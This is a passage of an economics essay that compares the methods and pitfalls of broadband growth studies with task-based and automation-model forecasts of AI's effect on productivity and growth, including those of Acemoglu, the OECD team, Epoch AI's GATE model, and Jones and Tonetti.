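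Cai and Wu then predicted broadband from each city's number of telephones in 1984 and the ruggedness of its land, each multiplied by national penetration. The estimate rose from 0.4 to between 1.5 and 2.1. Jed Kolko's 2012 study of American localities has the same pattern. He used the slope of the land as his instrument because cables are more expensive to lay on steep ground. According to Cai and Wu, he found that 1% more broadband raised growth over seven years by 0.06% in a plain regression and by 0.64% with the instrument.

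In both studies, as in the one by Czernich and her co-authors, the correction raised the estimate instead of lowering it. Noise in the broadband figures could hardly explain a tenfold rise. More likely, flat land helps in other ways, since roads, factories and houses are also cheaper to build on it. Cai and Wu control for growth in road freight and passengers, and their estimates stay about the same, but this covers only one of the other channels. The plain estimate of 0.4 is probably the safer figure, though it may contain some reverse causality.

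They also calculate a 21% social return on China's broadband investment, higher than the return on traditional infrastructure. The calculation counts a gain to one city as a gain to China.

### German firms

Fabritz (2015), in *Investment in ICT*, a thesis written at the ifo Institute in Munich with financial support from Deutsche Telekom, compared changes in German firms' employment and revenue with changes in broadband availability in their municipalities. Comparing changes removes the influence of permanent differences between firms. She found no effect on average. Firms in East Germany and small service firms seemed to gain, but she had split the sample in many ways, including by region, size, industry and earlier broadband coverage. We would expect about one in twenty such subgroups to show a significant effect by chance.

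In a separate analysis of rural municipalities, Fabritz found a positive effect on employment, which she called small. In what appears to be an earlier version, reviewed by the What Works Centre, ten percentage points more coverage raised the share of people in work by 0.039 points on average, and by 0.15 points in places more than 32 kilometres from a large city. At those rates, going from no coverage to full coverage would add about 39 jobs in an average municipality with 10,000 working-age residents, or 150 in a remote one.

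### What users paid, and what GDP misses

Shane Greenstein and Ryan McDevitt added up what broadband was worth to its American users. Households and firms paid about $28 billion for it in 2006, but much of that replaced spending on slower dial-up connections, so only $8.3 billion to $10.6 billion was new revenue. They estimated that consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, added another $4.8 billion to $6.7 billion. New revenue and consumer surplus together came to $13 billion to $17 billion, a little over 0.1% of American GDP.

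The World Bank's coefficient implies that the broadband rich countries had in 2006 would add about 2.25 percentage points to their growth every year. A single year's boost would be about twenty times as large as everything Greenstein and McDevitt counted. Their accounting leaves out any productivity gains to businesses beyond what those businesses paid for the connection. Both figures could be right only if those gains were enormous, but the studies of Hull and of German firms found none on average.

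GDP includes the new revenue but not the consumer surplus. If someone would pay $60 a month for a connection that costs $40, GDP includes the $40 but not the $20 of surplus. If the price then falls to $30, spending falls even though the customer is better off. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but this is difficult when a new service replaces an old one or when the service is free.

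Estimates of the missing value differ widely. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow valued the internet by the time people spend on it, and got 2% to 3% of full income, which includes the value of leisure. Koutroumpis gives this as $2,500 to $3,800, evidently per user. Greenstein and McDevitt's surplus estimate is about $16 to $22 per American. Goolsbee and Klenow valued the whole internet, while Greenstein and McDevitt valued only the upgrade from a slow connection to a fast one. A person may spend hours online every day and still not be willing to pay much for a faster line. Neither figure belongs in a forecast of GDP, though a government deciding whether broadband is worth having should consider both.

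### Why local gains do not add up to a national one

Kolko found that employment growth was 6.4 percentage points higher in American areas that went from no broadband provider to between one and three. But wages and the share of residents in work did not change. People had moved in, and those moves would have shown up as lost jobs in the places they left.

Acosta and Baldomero-Quintana (2022), in *Quality of Communications Infrastructure, Local Structural Transformation, and Inequality*, found something similar with much faster connections. They predicted internet speeds in 2018 from each county's distance to the lines of ARPANET, the American military network that preceded the internet. Counties with faster internet grew more and shifted towards services that employ highly skilled people, while retail and restaurants made up a smaller share of their economies. Part of the growth came from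 skilled workers moving to these counties, so a national total would have to subtract what the other counties lost.

The error can also go the other way. Briglauer, Dürr and Gugler (2019), in *A Retrospective Study on the Regional Benefits and Spillover Effects*, estimated that one percentage point more coverage with fast broadband raises a German county's GDP by 0.05%, and that the effect almost doubles when they include neighbouring counties' coverage. They note that a neighbour's broadband could help a county through extra income and shared knowledge, or harm it by drawing away workers and firms. Neighbouring counties also tend to boom together, which could produce the larger estimate without any spillover.

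The table shows how far a comparison can be from the truth. Two invented towns each produce 100, and only Town A gets broadband.

| What happens | Town A | Town B | Gap between the towns | Gain for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town B is unaffected | 105 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Firms move from B to A | 105 | 95 | 10 | 0 |
| Some of A's gain spreads to B | 105 | 103 | 2 | 8 |
| Both use better services developed for broadband elsewhere | 104 | 104 | 0 | 8 |

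A difference-in-differences measures the gap. It equals the national gain only in the first row.

A firm that uses broadband to cut its costs can undercut its rivals and grow at their expense. If all firms do so, prices fall, customers get most of the benefit, and revenue may not rise at any firm. Gabriel Ahlfeldt and colleagues estimated that a basic connection is worth 2.8% of the price of a British home, but this is a premium over homes with a worse connection. Likewise, connecting every home would not necessarily raise home prices by 2.8% overall.

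The effects that all places share are the hardest to estimate, because the controls for each year remove whatever is common to every town. Online shops, cloud software and cheaper video calls exist because millions of people have fast connections, and a town benefits from them partly through connections elsewhere. The zero estimate for Hull therefore doesn't prove that broadband did nothing for Britain, and multiplying Kolko's 6.4 points by the number of places without broadband wouldn't give the total gain from connecting them.

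Cross-country estimates have the advantage that moves between towns cancel out within a national total. But they miss any effect broadband had on all countries at once, and they reintroduce the endogeneity that the local studies were designed to avoid.

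## AI forecasts that add up savings task by task

Most people who forecast AI's effect on output estimate how much AI saves on single tasks, such as answering a customer's question or writing a piece of code, and add up the savings. Adding up cost savings avoids one problem of the local broadband studies, because a firm that only takes customers from a rival saves no costs and so adds nothing to the total. Almost all of these forecasters use the same rule for adding, so their forecasts differ mainly in the numbers they put into it.

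### Hulten's theorem

The American economist Charles Hulten published the rule in 1978. Suppose an economy spends 100 on everything it produces, and 5 of that goes on drafting documents. AI then cuts the cost of drafting by 20%. The economy can now produce the same things for 99, so its TFP has risen by about 1%. That is the task's share of costs times the saving, 5% × 20%. With many tasks, the gains add up:

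TFP gain = (share of task 1 × saving in task 1) + (share of task 2 × saving in task 2) + …

If AI affects only some tasks, this comes to the share of output in those tasks times the average saving in them.

Hulten showed that the formula can leave out how firms respond to a change in costs if the change is small. Once drafting is cheaper, firms will draft more, hire different people and change suppliers. But a firm in a competitive market has already divided its spending so that moving a dollar from one task to another would gain it nothing. After a small fall in one cost, moving a few dollars gains it almost nothing. The proof assumes competition and constant returns, meaning that doubling the inputs doubles the output.

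### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, circulated the best-known forecast of this kind in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of American output within ten years and cut their cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives 0.66%, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Each of the two numbers is itself a product:

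| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output in tasks that AI could speed up | 19.9% | Ratings of tasks against 2023 language models |
| Share of those tasks where AI would pay | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Labour cost saved in them | 27% | Average of two studies of workers |
| Labour's share of costs in them | 53.5% | Industry data |

The first input comes from Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, who had people and the language model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. The tasks came from O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves. Economists call a task "exposed" if it meets this test. The ratings are judgements about what should be possible, and nobody timed workers doing the tasks.

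The second comes from a different technology, computer vision, which is software that interprets images. Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that at current costs American firms would save money by using it in only 23% of the tasks it could do. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) point out that using this figure for the next ten years assumes that AI will get no cheaper. In Svanberg's projections, the share rises to about 50% if costs fall by 22% a year and to about 80% if they halve every year. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), economists at the OECD and Harvard, report in *AI Meets Trade* that prices for AI models of a given quality have fallen faster than that, by about 80% in two years. But a firm also pays to connect a model to its own systems and check the results, so its total costs will fall more slowly.

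To estimate the labour saving, Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain among customer service agents and a 40% gain in professional writing. He left out a study in which programmers gained 56% because he thought the task too narrow. The 14% was for the agents' first month with the AI tool, and Aghion and Bunel note that the gain later settled at about 25%. Using that later figure and including the programmers raises the average to 40%.

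The first and third inputs also don't match. A task counts as exposed if AI can at least halve the time it takes, but the formula uses a saving of only 27%. Using 50% would raise the forecast from 0.66% to 1.2%. Acemoglu's choice is defensible, since the 27% comes from studies that measured actual work and the raters were guessing. But if the raters' guesses are unreliable, it is unclear whether 19.9% is the right share of output to multiply by.

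The fourth input, the labour share, has already changed once. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes an April 2024 version of Acemoglu's abstract, which put the gain at 0.71%. That figure fits a labour share of 57%, which Aghion and Bunel still use. Acemoglu argued that even these small gains could be exaggerated, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. He expected AI to do less well on tasks where good decisions depend on context and success is hard to measure.

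### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but assumed 60% exposure, a 50% chance that using AI is profitable in an exposed task, a 40% saving and a 57% labour share. Multiplying these gives 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's forecast. The table starts with his inputs and replaces them with theirs, first one at a time and then all together.

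| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Labour's share of costs: 53.5% to 57% | 0.07 |
| Labour cost saved: 27% to 40% | 0.10 |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays: 23% to 50% | 0.14 |
| Share of output exposed: 19.9% to 60% | 0.20 |
| All four | 0.68 |

Differences in exposure matter most, multiplying the forecast by 3.0, compared with 2.2 for the share of tasks where AI is profitable and 1.5 for the saving per task. Economists could easily disagree by that much about any one of these, but together they produce a tenfold gap.

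The 60% exposure figure is also the weakest of Aghion and Bunel's numbers. It comes from a study that rated the abilities people need in their jobs instead of the tasks they do. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that it is a share of tasks, not of GDP, but assume the two are about the same. A broader measure of exposure includes tasks that AI helps with less, so the average saving should be lower. But they combined the broadest measure with savings from coding, writing and customer service, where AI was already known to help.

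They call 0.68 a median estimate, within a range from 0.07 to 1.24. The low end comes from multiplying all the lowest inputs together, and the high end from multiplying all the highest. Multiplying the middle values of the inputs' ranges would give 0.43, so 0.68 leans optimistic.

### How many firms will use AI

Filippucci and other OECD economists have published three rounds of forecasts since 2024. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025), in *Miracle or Myth*, present the first round, which uses this formula for each sector:

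TFP gain = gain on a task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms that adopt AI

The forecast uses a 30% gain on a task, the average of the most precise studies. Unlike Acemoglu's, it doesn't multiply that gain by labour's share of costs, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees a desk and a computer. This change alone would raise Acemoglu's forecast from 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points a year.

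The OECD team uses the same exposure ratings as Acemoglu but gets a much higher estimate of exposure from them. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, put the OECD figure at 35% and Acemoglu's at 20%. The OECD's highest forecast implies about 50%, because it also counts tasks that would need extra software built on top of a language model.

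*Miracle or Myth* bases its adoption rates on the share of American firms that used earlier technologies ten years after a user-friendly version appeared, which was 23% for electricity and 40% for computers and the internet. With low adoption, 30% × 35% × 23% gives 2.4% over ten years, and with high adoption, 30% × 50% × 40% gives 6%. These results match the paper's published range of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. Acemoglu also uses 23%, but this is a coincidence, since his figure is the share of image tasks worth automating.

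In the second round, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) added a scenario in which AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and reaches about 60% of firms in the leading countries. The highest forecast gain in American labour productivity rose from 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points a year, roughly in proportion to the rise in adoption from 40% to 60%. The mobile phone curve counts people because there were no figures for firms, and buying a phone is much easier than reorganising a company around a new tool.

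The third round, published in March 2026, covers the OECD and the G20. It starts from the share of firms that already use AI in their core business, which averages about 4% in the OECD, and assumes that adoption in every country follows the same S-shaped curve. The ten-year forecast is therefore sensitive to small differences in today's adoption rates, which are hard to measure. In Europe in 2024, about 3% of firms used AI in their core business, while 14% used it for any purpose.

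Many countries have no comparable survey, so the team estimated their adoption with a regression on digital infrastructure, skills and innovation. The regression estimate for India's current adoption was 0.04%, but other surveys suggested that AI was about 50% more common in India and China than in the United States. The team therefore added a version that assumed 9.3% adoption in both countries, more than 200 times the regression estimate for India.

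One input to the forecast therefore comes from a cross-country regression similar to those used for broadband. Reverse causality matters less here, because the regression only has to predict adoption, not explain it. But the regression has the same weakness as the World Bank's line for poor countries: it extends a pattern to countries unlike those that produced it. Filippucci and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are more uncertain.

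Their choice of central scenario is also open to question. They report that AI use by businesses rose by about 50% between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the United States, and that continuing on this path would bring adoption to about 60% in ten years. Yet they focus on the 40% scenario, because firms still need to invest in data, skills and reorganisation before AI changes their core business. The fast scenario raises the average gain by about half, and the slow one lowers it by about 40%.

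The third round also adds trade, because a country can gain from AI it doesn't use itself. If American firms write software more cheaply, Mexican firms pay less for it. Such gains make up to half of the total gain in some Latin American and central and eastern European countries. But a country that adopted no AI would also face cheaper competition for its own exports, so the team expects its gain to be limited.

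### Speed-ups too large for the theorem

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. The error hardly matters for a saving of 27%, but some recent inputs are much larger. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI makes a task 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while those published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, imply 9 to 12 times as fast.

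A task that becomes 12 times as fast takes 92% less time, so the saving can't be 1,200% or anything like it. What the economy gains depends on whether people then want more of the task. Take a task that makes up 5% of all costs:

| Speed-up | Gain if people want no more of the task | Gain if they keep spending 5% on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 12 times | 4.8% | 13% |

In the first case, the economy saves most of the 5% and can save little more. In the second, people buy 12 times as much of the task, and the extra output counts too. A forecaster can ignore the difference for Acemoglu's speed-ups, but for Anthropic's, the forecast also depends on demand for the cheaper task, which can nearly triple the result.

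Tasks also depend on one another. A lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to meet clients and wait for court dates. Anthropic forecast 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for the United States, and 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in large estimates, as did the companies behind some of the broadband and mobile studies, though it also published the lower figures.

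The OECD team tested the same problem, which economists call Baumol's growth disease, for whole sectors. Sectors whose productivity grows fast tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their prices fall and people spend the savings elsewhere. In American computer and electronics manufacturing, TFP rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the sector's share of output fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. That growth would have added about 4.8% to American TFP if weighted by the sector's initial share, and about 3.7% if weighted by its final share, so the correction is fairly modest even in this extreme case. Bontadini and colleagues report that it was also small in most of the OECD scenarios, though those scenarios did not include 12-fold speed-ups.

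### Adding an effect on innovation

In all these forecasts, AI makes existing work cheaper, so the gains end once everyone uses it. Filippo Bontadini, Carol Corrado, Jonathan Haskel and Cecilia Jona-Lasinio add the possibility that AI also speeds up the creation of new knowledge. They divide the economy into an upstream sector, which produces software, research, designs and other knowledge that firms can sell or use, and a downstream sector, which uses that knowledge to make everything else.

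If AI makes upstream productivity grow faster than productivity elsewhere, the economy gains in two ways. Upstream output grows faster, and because knowledge keeps getting cheaper compared with other goods, the rest of the economy uses more of it. In simplified form, the long-run result is:

extra growth = (upstream share of output + knowledge capital's share of income ÷ labour's share of income) × upstream lead

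The upstream lead is how many points a year faster productivity grows upstream than elsewhere. Bontadini and colleagues put the output of knowledge at about 10% to 15% of GDP. If it is 12%, knowledge capital also earns 12% of income, and labour earns 60%, then the bracket is 0.12 + 0.12/0.60, or 0.32. An upstream lead of about 3 points a year then adds 1 point to growth.

Their central estimates are at most 1 extra percentage point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe. They argue partly that AI's effect is already visible in American statistics. Labour productivity grew by 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017 and 2.0% from 2017 to 2024, and they attribute half of the increase to making and using software.

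The timing is a problem, as it was in the World Bank's regression. Most of those years came before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and even in 2024 only about 4% of American firms used AI in their core business. Some of the growth may still be due to AI, because Bontadini and colleagues are counting machine learning in general, which software companies used well before ChatGPT. But they count the contribution of all software, including the many programs that have nothing to do with AI.

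### The forecasts in one unit

Forecasters report gains in either TFP or labour productivity (output per worker or per hour), as either ten-year totals or yearly rates. Labour productivity rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when capital becomes more productive. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), a column by the OECD team, multiplies TFP gains by 1.5 to allow for this, as does the table below. The multiplier is an assumption. Bontadini and colleagues quote Acemoglu's forecast as 0.12 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, while multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.10.

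Two forecasts in the table use other methods. In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years after it became widely used. They relied on studies that found workers' productivity grew about 2.6% a year faster at firms that had adopted AI. Firms that adopt early may have been growing faster anyway, so this forecast could have the same bias as the broadband regressions.

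Aghion and Bunel's second method compares AI with earlier technologies. European labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year to 3.1% when electricity spread in the 1920s, a gain of 1.3 points. American growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the internet boom, a gain of 0.8 points. The method attributes the whole acceleration to one technology, so the estimate also includes the effects of any other changes in those years.

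| Forecast | Place | Labour productivity growth, points a year | Level or growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | United States | 1.5 | Level |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | United States | 0.1 | Level |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, task formula | Advanced economies | 0.1–1.9, central 1.0 | Level |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, earlier technologies | Advanced economies | 0.8–1.3 | Level |
| OECD team, 2024 | United States | 0.4–0.9 | Level |
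| OECD team, 2025 | United States, United Kingdom | 0.4–1.3 | Level |
| OECD team, 2025 | Italy, Japan | 0.2–0.8 | Level |
| Bontadini and colleagues, 2025 | United States; Europe | Up to 1.0; 0.3 | Growth |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | United States | 1.8, or 0.7–1.2 after adjustments | Level |
| OECD team, 2026, central scenario | OECD and G20 countries | 0.1–1.0 | Level |

Most forecasts from 2025 and 2026 put the American gain at around 1 point a year, well above Acemoglu's estimate and below Goldman Sachs's. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, a review by the OECD team of Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), gives 0.3 to 0.7 points of TFP, which is 0.5 to 1.1 in the table's unit. For comparison, the team estimates that computers and the internet added 1 to 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth between 1995 and 2005.

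Stating a one-off gain as a yearly figure makes it look like a lasting rise in growth. Acemoglu's 0.66% is a one-off gain spread over ten years, so the equivalent 0.07 points a year need not continue in year eleven. Aghion and Bunel say the rise in growth is temporary and ends when the whole economy has adopted AI. They think AI could raise growth permanently if it helps people produce new ideas, but they don't estimate by how much.

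In the model of Bontadini and colleagues, the extra growth continues after the ten years, but this depends on the upstream sector keeping its lead indefinitely, and the evidence for that lead covers only a few years. In the OECD forecasts, adoption reaches only about 40% in the leading countries by the end of the ten years, so some of the one-off gain would come later.

### What the forecasts share with the broadband estimates

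The broadband researchers had to infer broadband's effect from differences in growth, so they could mistake an effect of growth for its cause. A task-based forecast doesn't use growth figures. If a country booms and its firms buy more AI, the exposure ratings and measured savings stay the same. Some of the savings were also measured in experiments that gave the AI tool to people chosen at random, so those people were not faster to begin with.

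These forecasts are weakest where they extend the results of those experiments to the whole economy. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity* that many participants were told to use the tool and trained to use it well, whereas ordinary workers may not know how. Researchers also tend to study tasks where they expect AI to help. A forecaster who applies three or four such results to a third of the economy is extrapolating about as far as the World Bank did when it estimated the effect of ten more broadband lines per 100 people in countries that had three.

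The forecasts also agree partly because they share inputs. Acemoglu and all three OECD rounds use the exposure ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors, and Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and the OECD team all rely on mostly the same few studies of customer service, writing and coding. If those ratings are wrong, most of the forecasts in the table are wrong in the same direction. Kenny found similar overlap in the Broadband Commission's reports, where six studies drew on about three pieces of evidence.

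The OECD presented its AI estimates to governments in a 2026 report on growth and competitiveness. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) describes the report's chart, which shows slow, medium and fast adoption for seven countries. The three scenarios are better than the Broadband Commission's single number, but they don't account for doubts about the 30% gain.

The best defence of these forecasts is that anyone can see and change their inputs. For example, raising the share of tasks where AI is profitable from 23% to 50% raises the estimate from 0.07 to 0.14 points a year. A finance minister could not adjust the World Bank's coefficient of 0.121 in this way, because it combined the effect of broadband with everything that made countries rich enough to buy it. Surveys will also show each year whether adoption is following the 40% path or the 60% one.

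Forecasters have updated their estimates of adoption, but not their assumptions about AI's abilities. The OECD's March 2026 paper still uses exposure ratings for language models as of 2023. Its "expanded capabilities" version, meant to allow for progress, adds software to those same models. The assumed 30% gain hasn't changed since 2024 either, although the paper cites newer studies of legal work that found gains of 34% to 140%.

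## AI forecasts from models of automation, and where the comparison with broadband breaks down

The task-based forecasts count the savings from AI on tasks it could already help with a few years ago. Other economists and AI researchers model how AI takes over more tasks each year, and some forecast far larger effects. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts of AI's contribution to growth that range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year.

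The article understates the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek. It calls the difference 25-fold, comparing Acemoglu's 0.71% with GDP growth of 18% a year in Korinek's scenario. But 0.71% is a total for ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. If the economy would otherwise grow at 2%, AI adds 16 points a year in Korinek's scenario, more than 200 times as much.

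### How automation could produce very fast growth

Growth is usually called explosive when output rises by more than 30% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, while at 2% it takes 35.

In an ordinary economy, investment brings diminishing returns because the number of workers grows slowly. Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 27%, if capital earns 35% of income. If firms could also build workers, in the form of chips that run AI, they could double both machines and workers, which would double output.

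Suppose AI can do every job and the economy reinvests 30% of its output. Suppose also that each year, machines and chips produce output worth half their own value and 5% of them wear out. The stock of machines and chips then grows by 30% × 0.5 − 5%, or 10% a year, and output grows at the same rate. If better chips raise yearly output to the full value of the stock, growth rises to 25%.

Automating research could push growth higher still. Everyone can use a discovery at once, but the number of human researchers limits how fast discoveries come. If AI can do research, the number of researchers grows with the supply of chips. AI researchers can then improve chips and software, which allows more AI researchers to run, and the growth rate may keep rising. Whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

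In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and found that growth models consistently produce explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI reaches near-complete automation.

### GATE, step by step

The research group Epoch AI built one of the most detailed models of this process and described it in *GATE* (2025). Users can change its settings on a website. With the default settings, it works like this:

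1. Money buys computing power. In 2025 the world produces $110 trillion and spends $200 billion of it on AI hardware. Expanding quickly costs disproportionately more, because chip factories take about two years to build, and the model writes off 30% of the hardware each year.
2. Research makes the money go further. Hardware research makes new chips cheaper, and software research gets more out of every chip, old or new. Both kinds of progress slow down as they approach a ceiling.
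3. Training sets what AI can do. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and all of them once developers train a system with about 10^36.5 operations, adjusted for better software. That is some 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Most of the automation comes in the last six tenfold increases, each of which adds roughly 15% of all tasks.
4. The rest of the computing power runs the trained systems. The model converts it into "digital workers", meaning the number of people who could do the same work. People who lose a task to AI move to the tasks that remain.
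5. Human and digital workers, together with ordinary machines and buildings, produce the world's output. An imaginary planner divides it among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital so as to make people as well off as possible over time. The money for chips and research goes back into steps 1 and 2.

GATE leaves out AI's effects on research, except research into chips and AI software, and it holds total factor productivity constant. Its growth comes from adding digital workers and capital.

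In the default run of the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), economic growth can pass 20% a year when AI is able to do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% when AI can do about 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho then add three more cautious assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers never find other tasks. With these assumptions, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks.

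The default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 125 times the $200 billion the model starts from. The first two cautious changes together cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to 15%, which is still far more than the world is spending. They conclude that the world may be investing too little, but also that the model is probably wrong in important ways.

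They also worry that adding bottlenecks until the results look reasonable would force the model to produce a desired answer. This worry is fair, given what happened to the mobile phone model that Waverman and colleagues chose for its sensible results.

### Two tasks and a bottleneck

Economists who expect slower growth usually point to bottlenecks. Stanford economist Charles Jones calls them weak links. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, no matter how good its other parts were.

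A hypothetical law firm shows how this limits growth. It handles 100 cases a year, with half its staff drafting, which AI can do, and half working in court, which AI can't do. If every case needs fixed amounts of both, unlimited free drafting still leaves the firm with 100 cases. If all the drafters retrain for court, the firm can handle 200, but further improvements in AI drafting won't raise that number.

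Real firms can partly substitute one task for another. Better drafting might settle a dispute before it reaches a judge, so more drafting replaces some court time. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a firm can replace one task with the other. If it is zero, the firm needs the two tasks in fixed proportions. If it is one, each task's share of the budget stays the same, whatever the tasks cost. If it is between zero and one, a task that gets cheaper takes up a smaller share of the budget.

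With court time fixed, and D standing for the amount of drafting as a multiple of what the firm did before, the number of cases is:

cases = 100 × (½ × D^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

| Elasticity of substitution | Cases with 10 times as much drafting | Cases with unlimited drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 134 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 200 |
| 0.61 | 213 | 290 |
| 0.75 | 255 | 800 |
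| 1 | 316 | No limit |

GATE's default is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.61. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the main statement of the economists' case. With unlimited drafting, the firm gains 190 cases at an elasticity of 0.61 and 35 at 0.3.

The two camps get their elasticities from similar evidence. Epoch AI started from a review that put the elasticity for whole economies between 0.45 and 0.87, converted both ends into ρ and used the midpoint. If it had used the midpoint of the elasticities, 0.66, the law firm's limit would be about 380 cases, not 290. Jones and Tonetti rely on a review with a mean of 0.3, although they also cite newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7.

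Studies of this kind usually measure how easily machines replace labour overall, not how easily one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti argue that the overall figure must be higher, because firms respond to cheaper machines partly by giving them new tasks. By that argument, GATE's default is too high. Jones and Tonetti's own figure of 0.3 may also be too high, though the newer estimates would allow a larger value.

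There is also direct evidence that the elasticity is below one. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that firms spent a smaller part of their budgets on it while using far more.

The elasticity matters even more when the model is applied to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which AI does a third of all work, by value, for free and without limit. GDP rises by less than 20% if the elasticity is 0.3 but more than triples if it is 0.75. If AI does only software work, which is about 2% of GDP, GDP rises by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less at 0.3.

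Bottlenecks do not rule out a period of fast growth, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out. If AI did 95% of tasks for free, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives an economy 3.6 times as large at an elasticity of 0.3 and about 100 times as large at 0.61. Spread over twenty years, those gains amount to growth of roughly 7% or 26% a year. Both are level effects, since growth would afterwards fall back to the rate at which people improve at the last 5% of tasks, but that would matter little to people during those twenty years.

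### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which AI speeds up research as well as production. They based it on American data since 1950, which suggest that machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. The gain from automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year.

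The two main scenarios differ in how fast machines improve. In the first, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the equations, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the work.

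Even the growth explosion takes decades, because each task that people still do limits the gains from automating the others. Jones also argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of these weak links are gone.

AI optimists think this is still too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites 13% growth by 2040 for Jones's fastest scenario but predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come earlier. Jones's March draft gave just under 10% for that scenario, and its cover warns that the numbers may change. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

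### What economists and forecasters expect

The largest survey on this question supports Coey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public about American growth. They described three possible states of AI in 2030:

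- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth. The last column gives the range from the median pessimistic forecast to the median optimistic one. Respondents saw a one-in-ten chance of a result beyond either end.

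| Group | Overall forecast, 2025–29 | Overall forecast, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 | Range, rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

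Government and private forecasters typically expect growth of about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, so the economists' 2.5% already includes some optimism. Their median is only 3.5% even if machines are better than people at most things. In GATE, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, even after its most cautious adjustments, which is above the AI experts' optimistic figure.

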